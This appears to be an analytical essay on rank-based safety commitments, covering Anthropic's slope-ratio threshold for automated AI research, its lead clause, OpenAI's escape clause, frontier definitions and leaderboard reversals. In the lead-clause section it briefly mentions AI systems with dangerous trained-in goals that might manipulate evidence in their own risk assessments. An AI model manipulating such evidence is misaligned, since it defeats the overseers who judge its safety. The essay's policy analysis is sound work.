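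Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. It argues that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect steady progress instead. Excluding that case fits the purpose of the threshold but makes the threshold harder to cross. AI could be responsible for more than half of all progress without meeting the first condition, and only the complete replacement of Anthropic's researchers would then trigger the threshold.

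### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Anthropic first used an index in this way for Claude Mythos Preview, five days after the April revision took effect. It had previously relied on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them was clearly below the threshold, but recent models did too well for the tasks to show that they were below it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the replacement, the Anthropic ECI. The index combines results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly internal to Anthropic. Outsiders can repeat the method with public scores but not with the data Anthropic used. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal and external results, so the scores are not comparable with those on Epoch's index.

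To measure acceleration, Anthropic took the best setting of each Claude model and kept only the models that set a new high. It then fitted one line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. Changing the index's unit would multiply both slopes by the same amount, so it would not affect the ratio.

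Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so a company could report that the pace of progress had nearly doubled or more than quadrupled, depending on which breakpoint it chose.

For example, suppose a company releases a model every four months, and each scores 2 points higher than the last, a gain of 6 points a year, but the newest model scores 6 points higher than the one before it. The table uses a straight line from each breakpoint to the newest model.

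| Breakpoint | Gain since then | Yearly rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models before the newest | 10 points in 12 months | 10 points | 1.7 |
| Two models before | 8 points in 8 months | 12 points | 2.0 |
| One model before | 6 points in 4 months | 18 points | 3.0 |

All three ratios describe the same jump. An early breakpoint makes the jump look smaller, while a late one makes the result depend on a single pair of models. Only later releases can show whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know which. Under the policy, Anthropic should measure its fastest earlier rate over at least three generations of models, but there is no minimum period for measuring the new rate.

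### How reliable the measurement was

Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Mythos Preview's score varied widely, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and so gave little information about its ability.

Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. Random subsets don't capture most of this uncertainty, because if most of a collection tests programming, most of a random 80% of it will too. Anthropic used the benchmarks it normally tracks, which prevented it from choosing new ones to suit the result, but it admits that this is also a selection.

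The company also tested the slope ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and it says these tests confirmed that the ratio was relatively stable. Yet it concludes from the same evidence that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes", which fits the published range better.

Ho and colleagues had already found that this kind of test produces many false alarms. In simulated data where progress never accelerated, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate varied from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise in the data and the length of the observation period. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. Their method set the breakpoint automatically and used models from many companies, so these figures may not apply exactly to Anthropic's test, which used far fewer models.

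In the real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, a ratio of 1.95. AI systems did little AI research at that time, so progress can nearly double for other reasons. This is a good argument for requiring evidence about the cause.

### Why Anthropic decided that the threshold was not crossed

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up and based its decision on what had caused the speedup. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the rate of progress.

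Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Their accounts are the most direct evidence, but the public can't check them because Anthropic has kept the details secret for commercial or research reasons. It gave outside reviewers more information.

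The slope ratio is also retrospective. It reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any help from AI came from earlier models, while the threshold is meant to measure what Mythos Preview itself can do for future research. This argument is sound, but it limits the index as a safeguard. An index can show that a model has accelerated research only after its successors exist, so a normal slope ratio could not show that a new model is below the threshold either.

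Anthropic's third reason was that higher productivity does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

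Suppose progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power *e*. If doubling progress takes a 40-fold uplift in productivity, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by about 1.3 times. If *e* were 0.5, a fourfold uplift would double progress. The conclusion depends heavily on *e*, and Anthropic gives no figure for it in the card. Staff may also misjudge their own productivity.

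The last reason was that when Anthropic followed up on early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, it found that the model's contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had reported.

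In making the decision, Anthropic relied most on its daily experience with Mythos Preview, not on any of these four. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Outside testers found that the model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. They also found that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

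This seems a reasonable basis for the decision, since a slope ratio anywhere between 1.86 and 4.3 could not settle the question. But it means Anthropic used its own judgement to decide the outcome, and the company said it was less confident than for any previous model.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5

Anthropic kept the index in later assessments and added other internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 puts the new model's capabilities "on the expected trendline of improvement". It also reports that the model is well below the level of Anthropic's engineers, and METR's tests were consistent with that.

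The summary of the card doesn't specify which trendline it means, and readers need to know this to tell a faster rate of progress from a one-off jump. In the invented example, a model released four months after the jump with a gain of 6 points would be exactly on the new trend but would also be evidence that the rate had tripled. A model on the old trend would suggest that the jump was a one-off.

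Claude Opus 5 followed in late July, after the threshold had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its AI research ability as comparable to Mythos 5's and concludes that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold. Anthropic also judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. Under the method Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, a model that does not set a new high on the index adds nothing to the trend, so a release like this may provide no new evidence about acceleration.

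The July wording also fits the index better. In April, Anthropic argued that if overall progress was not accelerating, AI could not be accelerating it. That does not follow, because AI could be offsetting a slowdown in progress from other sources while the index still shows a steady trend. Under the July wording, a steady trend is enough to rule out crossing the threshold by this route, provided the index measures the trend correctly.

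## Commitments that refer to a developer's rank

Anthropic's lead clause has two conditions. One is its threshold for automated AI research. The other concerns its competitors, so an index of Anthropic's own progress can't show whether it is met. Other companies and governments have referred to rank in their commitments by mentioning "overall more powerful" models or a project that is close to building advanced AI. None of the commitments below uses a leaderboard position as its trigger. In most of them, the company that made the promise also decides whether it applies.

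### Claude 3 and the trailing pledge

The best-known pledge to trail other developers is attributed to Anthropic, which may never have made it. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 and said that its largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Some people who followed the company closely saw the release as a broken promise, because they believed Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, both said they had a similar understanding.

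No explicit public promise is known. The closest is Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. In it, the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and began to release it once the gap to the best public systems was smaller. Anthropic was describing a past decision and did not promise to repeat it, though a reader could easily take the passage as a policy of following and not leading. Private assurances may have gone further, but without a text, outsiders can't check what they covered, including whether they restricted the training of stronger models as well as their release.

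Even people who agreed that there was a promise could disagree about whether Claude 3 broke it. One defender of the release argued that the model had made a clear gain only on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and that it trailed GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The table compares scores from Anthropic's launch post with scores that Microsoft researchers had reported for GPT-4 Turbo using prompts tuned for each test.

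| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo with tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 50.4% | 35.7% | Not stated |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.1% | 52.9% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.0% | 92.0% | 95.3% |

Opus scored higher than the original GPT-4 on all five tests, and its lead was larger on HumanEval than on GPQA. The defender's argument therefore works only if the newer GPT-4 is the right comparison. Opus scored lower than that model on all four tests where both have scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its launch post that others had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4. But the Microsoft team reached 90.1% on MMLU with an elaborate method that combined several answers to each question, so this comparison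 wasn't fair either.

A pledge like this depends on how a new model compares with the best one already available, and the company releasing it decides whether the difference is "meaningful". A model that beat every public rival by a wide margin on nearly every test would clearly have broken the pledge. Claude 3's results were not that strong, and the pledge was worded too informally for the two sides to settle the argument.

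Anthropic no longer presents itself as a follower, whatever its position was in 2024. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment contradicts the reasoning behind a pledge to trail other developers, though Amodei was less absolute in his later essay.

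### The two conditions of the lead clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the lead clause in February, in an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, from July, has the same wording. The clause applies if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic has developed, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
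- Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".

The clause combines an absolute threshold with a comparison. Anthropic would have no duty under the clause if its model was below the threshold, even if that model topped every leaderboard. It would also have no duty if a rival was about to cross the threshold. But Anthropic could trail on several leaderboards and still be the first company to automate AI research.

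The second condition is much harder to establish than a current lead. Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its rivals have not released and may not have finished training. Public benchmark scores, purchases of computing power and published research would give some indication, but a competitor could keep its most important advance secret. The appendix acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

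The policy also doesn't specify how long "soon" is. Suppose Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model in March and is certain that its nearest rival will have one in July. In ordinary use, "soon" could mean within three months, in which case the clause applies, or within six, in which case it doesn't.

### The duty to delay and when it ends

If both conditions hold, Anthropic must have "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", along the lines of its recommendations for the whole industry. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. For a model that automates AI research, those recommendations cover three kinds of danger:

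- Outsiders, including teams backed by the most capable states, must not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
- Malicious employees with the highest level of access must not gain a significant ability to cause one. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone in the company, including the chief executive.
- The model itself must be unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, for example because of dangerous goals that it acquired in training.

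This is a demanding standard. Anthropic also warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company that took the standard seriously could need many months to meet it.

However, the duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is *g* months ahead and pauses, while its rivals continue at the same pace. Its lead then shrinks by one month for every month of delay. If the smallest lead it considers significant is *L* months, and the safety work takes *s* months, then the delay lasts

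min(*s*, *g* − *L*)

If Anthropic has a four-month lead, treats two months as the minimum significant lead and needs six months for safety work, the delay ends after two months with four months of the work left. If it considered a one-month lead significant, it would have to wait three months. The policy doesn't specify this minimum, *L*, so the company could choose it after the pause had begun.

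The clause also stops applying more easily than it starts. It starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors, but stops as soon as Anthropic no longer *believes* that its lead is significant. A rumour about a rival's new model could change that belief, but a rumour that rivals had fallen behind would never count as clear evidence. Anthropic may have chosen the looser standard for stopping because a company that waited for proof that a rival had caught up would already have lost its lead. Even so, both standards tend to reduce delay.

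### When a competitor is close

The appendix has a separate commitment for when competitors are close but careful. The table shows how the two commitments combine once Anthropic has a highly capable model.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
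| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| At least one of them cannot make such an argument | No duty to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgement |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both duties to delay. This follows from Anthropic's reason for changing the policy, but it also means the appendix requires the least when the industry is most dangerous. In June, Tech Trenches had made a similar objection to another Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

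Since April, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. This partly addresses the gap, but Anthropic could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

A third commitment compares safety measures rather than capabilities. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. The commitment applies regardless of who is ahead. Outsiders could check parts of it, such as whether Anthropic had adopted a rival's published method for blocking dangerous requests.

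### Who decides, and what would show a breach

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions about development and deployment. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Neither has to ask an outsider whether Anthropic has a significant lead.

Anthropic faces a stronger check when it wants to go ahead because competitors are creating similar dangers anyway. If it concludes that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, and justifies its decision partly by its small contribution to that risk, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors'. If this argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. These rules require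 the company to discuss its rank when it has the strongest incentive to claim that it isn't ahead, but they apply only if Anthropic first concludes that the industry's overall risk is high.

To prove that Anthropic broke the lead clause, a critic would have to show that the company had clear evidence that it was alone at the threshold and carried on without a strong safety argument. A large lead on public benchmarks wouldn't prove that. Internal forecasts of competitors' progress or messages between executives would be much better evidence, but the public rarely sees either.

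Employees are in the best position to notice a breach. Under version 3.4, at least 200 of them receive the full risk reports, and any employee can report a suspected violation anonymously. Anthropic also pays an outside organisation for a review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures and do not judge the substance of its decisions.

External experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and can publish their disagreements, which could make it hard for Anthropic to rely on a weak safety argument. They aren't required to assess whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, though they could raise the question if the report relied on it.

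### The announcement of November 2026

The first condition began to matter in practice in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a new filing eight days later that it had determined it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

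The day before that filing, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, and concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Applying the lead clause, however, requires a judgment about a specific model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop", and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a date for them.

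The definition adds to the uncertainty because Anthropic can meet the threshold through faster progress across all its models, and it is unclear which model would then count as highly capable. In February, Anthropic used a simpler test: whether a given model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The later revisions changed when the lead clause would apply but left its wording the same.

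*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it accepts that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

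A factor of 1.97 is below 2, but no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to reliably tell the two apart. The first condition of the lead clause may therefore have been met almost four months before Anthropic announced it, or may still not have been met in November.

The passages that Zinner quotes concern only Anthropic's own progress, so they do not show whether the second condition was met. It probably was not, because Anthropic is unlikely to have had clear evidence that OpenAI would not soon reach the same point. Amodei himself describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, and OpenAI's models were level with or ahead of Anthropic's on many benchmarks that autumn.

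Anthropic did delay its next model, but probably not because of the lead clause. Tech Trenches notes that the company disclosed the delay, of more than a month, on 26 October, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. Mathur reports that Amodei described the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety and security, and that no incident had prompted it. Outsiders can't confirm the delay because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. They would have the same problem checking a delay under the lead clause.

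Anthropic could also rewrite the lead clause instead of breaking it if the company found it too burdensome. The board can approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article from early November, reports that Anthropic was considering an update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

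### The case for the lead clause and the case against it

Anthropic hopes that conditional commitments will help prevent companies from lowering their standards for fear that others will. If several companies can demonstrate that they take safety seriously, each has less reason to cut corners. Anthropic stresses that these demonstrations must be "legible", meaning that competitors can understand and check them. This is a good argument for the commitment to match careful rivals, but it gives less support to the lead clause, which applies when there is no close rival to reassure.

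GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, defends the February rewrite on different grounds. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. A promise to stop regardless of competitors sounds stronger, but it protects nobody and may make the public too confident if everyone expects the company to abandon it under pressure. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything to compensate.

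Calvin complains, among other things, that Anthropic no longer has unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. The lead clause restores such a commitment in only one situation. Whether that is enough depends on how often the situation arises, and it may never arise if the leading companies stay within a few months of each other.

According to thezvi, Amodei responded to Calvin by listing decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including the delay of its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes give up part of a lead without a clause requiring it to, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do in a future case with far more money at stake. thezvi's more basic objection is that even the practices Anthropic wants other companies to copy fall well short of what the danger requires. If that is right, a lead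 that helps spread those practices is worth less than Anthropic thinks.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause has the opposite default, so the developer must hold back unless the exception applies. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer and later joined Anthropic, suggested an exception that, like the lead clause, compares future models, but also includes a judgement about which developers are careful.

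Even before the rewrite, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

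"Pause unless a careless rival is close" (an escape clause) and "pause if no rival is close" (a lead clause) differ most when the evidence is poor. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50% chance that a careless rival will soon have a highly capable model. If the escape clause requires proof of the rival's progress, Anthropic must pause because it lacks that proof. It may continue under the lead clause, because it also lacks clear evidence that no rival is close. Anthropic expects to be short of information in many cases, so whether a clause makes it pause or continue by default could matter more than the rest of the wording.

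OpenAI's escape clause requires such proof. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It set itself several conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
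- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Rank matters less here than it seems to, because the trigger is a fixed level of dangerous capability in the other developer's system, combined with weak safeguards. A company that trailed OpenAI on every leaderboard could meet it, and good safeguards would keep even a company far ahead from doing so. OpenAI decides whether the trigger has occurred, but this clause is easier to check than Anthropic's. OpenAI would breach it by relaxing safeguards without an announcement, and outside testers could detect this by trying the same dangerous requests before and after the change. They could also test whether OpenAI's public models still resisted those requests better than the competitor's.

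The last condition doesn't fully prevent a decline in standards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a careless developer releases a dangerous system at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than that developer. If other careful companies had the same clause, they could all end up just above the least careful one. The condition about overall risk is meant to stop this, but each company could argue that weakening its own safeguards makes little difference once the careless system is available.

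### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race in the last stages of development that left no time for safety precautions.

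The commitment compares how close two projects are to AGI. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Estimating that chance requires a forecast, and a current leaderboard provides only part of the evidence for it. A company could lead on every existing benchmark and still have less than a 50% chance of success in that time, for instance if the benchmarks left out abilities that most jobs require.

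OpenAI would also have to decide whether a competitor shared its values and took safety seriously enough. It could therefore conclude that the promise doesn't apply if it doubted that the other project was either close or safe. A breach would be clear only if OpenAI accepted both points and carried on competing.

The Charter's commitment applies when OpenAI is behind, whereas Anthropic's lead clause applies when Anthropic is ahead. In principle, the two could work together. If Anthropic was nearest to AGI and OpenAI kept its promise, Anthropic would lose its closest rival and could more easily conclude that it had a significant lead. The lead clause would then require Anthropic to make a strong safety argument before continuing, and it would be under less pressure to rush. This would work only if OpenAI trusted Anthropic and both companies agreed about who was ahead.

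### Commitments that apply only at the frontier

Governments have used rank mainly to decide which models a commitment covers. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers before release and publishing reports on what the models could do. Commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful" than the current industry frontier. The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models at that frontier.

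This definition can be read in two ways, and the difference in which models they cover grows over time. If the named models are a fixed baseline, the commitments cover any more powerful model, which includes almost every major model released since 2024. If the frontier moves with each release, the commitments cover only models that set a new overall high. Suppose three companies release models that score 60, 62 and 61 in that order, when the previous best is 50. The fixed reading covers all three, but the moving reading excludes the third, although it is more capable than the first and possibly just as dangerous.

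Applying the word "overall" also requires weighing one ability against another. The 2023 text gives no method for this, so each company had to judge its own model. The dispute over Claude 3, less than a year later, shows how difficult that could be. A company that wanted to respect the purpose of the commitments could avoid the problem by testing and reporting on every major release. The clearest evidence of a breach would be the release of a model obviously stronger than its predecessors without any safety report.

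At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition is broader than the moving version of the White House definition because it also covers a model that only equals the leader. In a near tie, it would plausibly include both models, and the companies wouldn't have to establish which ranked first.

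The definition gives no margin of error for "match", so one company might count a model two points behind the leader as a match while another might not. A model can also fall out of scope when a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model is just as dangerous as before. The definition is reasonable for identifying the developers that need a safety policy, but it would be a poor way to decide when a company may remove the protections from a model already in use.

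In the Seoul commitments, rank mostly affects which companies are covered. The companies promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, which do not depend on its leaderboard rank. It is also much easier to check whether a company has published a framework than to check a claim about which company is ahead.

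The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, uses a similar definition to place extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced ones. It also presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so regulators can usually start from a fixed number instead of ranking the models.

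## Whether rank reversal undermines a rank-based commitment

Suppose a company promises to delay its next model if its current one ranks first. Because rankings reverse so easily, a critic could argue that the promise is empty:

1. The promise applies only if the company ranks first.
2. Which company ranks first depends on the benchmarks and the aggregation rule.
3. Nothing in the promise selects the benchmarks or the rule.
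4. When reasonable choices give different leaders, the promise therefore doesn't determine whether the company must delay.
5. If the company interprets its own promise, it can choose the answer it prefers.

The gap in the wording gives the company this freedom only if the company also chooses the leaderboard. If an independent body picked one at random, the promise would be just as incomplete, but the company couldn't exploit that. There is also no gap when one model leads on every reasonable leaderboard. The argument's strength therefore depends on how often leaderboards disagree about the leader and who chooses which one counts when they do.

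The argument applies most directly to promises about current models, such as a trailing pledge. Anthropic's lead clause is about models that competitors will soon have, which no leaderboard ranks. But Anthropic's duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead", and the policy doesn't specify how to measure that lead.

### How often one company is clearly ahead

Zheng and Yang's experiment showed that reversals are most common among near ties, so they would rarely affect a promise that applied only to large leads. But large leads have become rare. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model led for more than 98. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, but notes that several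 leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this record as the lead changing hands 17 times. That overstates how often companies overtook each other, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. A later Epoch AI table, with data from 1 September 2026, also shows 17 changes of leading model, but only nine moved the lead to another company.

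| Date | New leader | Points ahead of the previous leader | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | 0.3 | 40 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.1 | 72 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.2 | 84 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI (o1-mini) | 6.6 | 200 |
| March 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.0 | 16 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | 2.4 | 216 |
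| November 2025 | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2.8 | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 2.0 | 180 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | 0.8 | At least 84 |

This count is more relevant because companies make the promises, and it makes the lead look more durable. The median company stayed ahead for 12 weeks, and OpenAI led for 73% of the period. But in eight of the nine handovers, the new leader was ahead by less than three points, while the 90% intervals for the top two models in September were each about six points wide. A company can also lead for months by a narrow margin. In July 2025, midway through OpenAI's longest run, xAI's Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model.

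The lead changed hands in June 2026 by so small a margin that Epoch AI's revisions reversed the order twice. ProPakistani reported the first result when Fable 5 came out.

| Edition of the index | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 161 | 160 | Anthropic |
| Early July 2026 | 161.0 | 161.3 | OpenAI |
| 1 September 2026 | 162.5 | 161.7 | Anthropic |

A promise tied to this index would have bound Anthropic in June, released it in July and bound it again by September. Epoch AI says that its revisions rarely change the rankings much. That may well be true of the whole list, but a clause about which developer leads depends on the top two places.

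The size of the lead also depended on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's model in June, with GPT-5.5 the closest. On Epoch AI's index in September, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points but led the closest model, the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, by only 0.8. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing Fable 5 with different OpenAI models.

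Some leads are clear. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it was 5.8 points ahead of the best model from another company, and the two models' 90% intervals didn't overlap. The gap between countries has been even clearer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind. Throughout that time, it would have been clear whether an American promise to slow down while ahead of China applied, but often unclear whether a similar promise between Anthropic and OpenAI did.

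### Clear cases of a vague term

A term can be useful without an exact boundary. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, even though it is unclear whether it covers roller skates.

"Significant lead" could work the same way. Suppose reasonable people would set the minimum significant lead anywhere between one month and six. Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975, treats a vague statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. On that view, Anthropic would definitely have a significant lead if it were a year ahead, and definitely not if it were a week ahead. A three-month lead would be a borderline case, significant under some acceptable minimums but not others, so it would be neither true nor false that Anthropic had a significant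 lead.

This answers the claim that the promise has no content. It helps less in practice because the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, often only a few months apart, which puts them in the borderline range.

"Lead" is also vague in a way that "vehicle" mostly isn't. In the 1960s, the philosopher William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree, as in "bald", from vagueness about which combination of features counts, as in "religion". Someone who loses enough hair is clearly bald, but if one company is ahead in mathematics and behind in hacking, a larger lead in mathematics won't settle whether it is ahead in the sense intended in the promise. Rank reversal mostly comes from this second kind of vagueness, so setting a minimum margin would not remove it.

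Lawyers face a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 50, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Standards are less expensive to write than rules but more expensive to apply, so they suit situations that are rare and hard to predict. A company alone at the threshold of automated AI research is a good example, which is a fair argument for leaving "significant" undefined.

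But a court, not the driver, decides whether a speed was unreasonable, and its decision gives later drivers a better idea of what the standard requires. Anthropic interprets its own lead clause, and if it decides privately that its lead is not significant, nobody else learns what counts as significant.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found this problem throughout the industry. It scored the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, with scores from 8% to 34%. Companies often used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and hedged important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider". This made it hard for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments.

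These findings also suggest that absolute thresholds share a weakness with rank-based commitments. A company with an absolute threshold can dispute whether a risk is "severe", much as a company with a lead clause can dispute whether a lead is "significant". Rank adds a further problem because a company can find a respectable published leaderboard that puts it second, instead of having to defend a strained reading of a word.

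Courts might eventually take a larger role. Stelling and colleagues report that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, but what counts as a violation is unclear. It is also unclear whether a court would ever apply the law to the lead clause, because Anthropic addresses some legal requirements in documents separate from the policy containing that clause.

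### What the promise is for

When the wording of a promise doesn't specify a measure, we can infer one from its purpose. For example, if someone promises to bring enough food for the guests, how much is enough depends on the number of guests. The two most common reasons for making a rank-based commitment lead to different measures.

A trailing pledge is meant to avoid provoking a race, so the relevant ranking is the one competitors see and react to. A famous leaderboard with faulty questions could be a better guide to their reactions than an accurate test that nobody follows. If the purpose is instead to contain danger, the relevant ranking is by hazardous capabilities, such as hacking or automating AI research, even if only the company knows the results.

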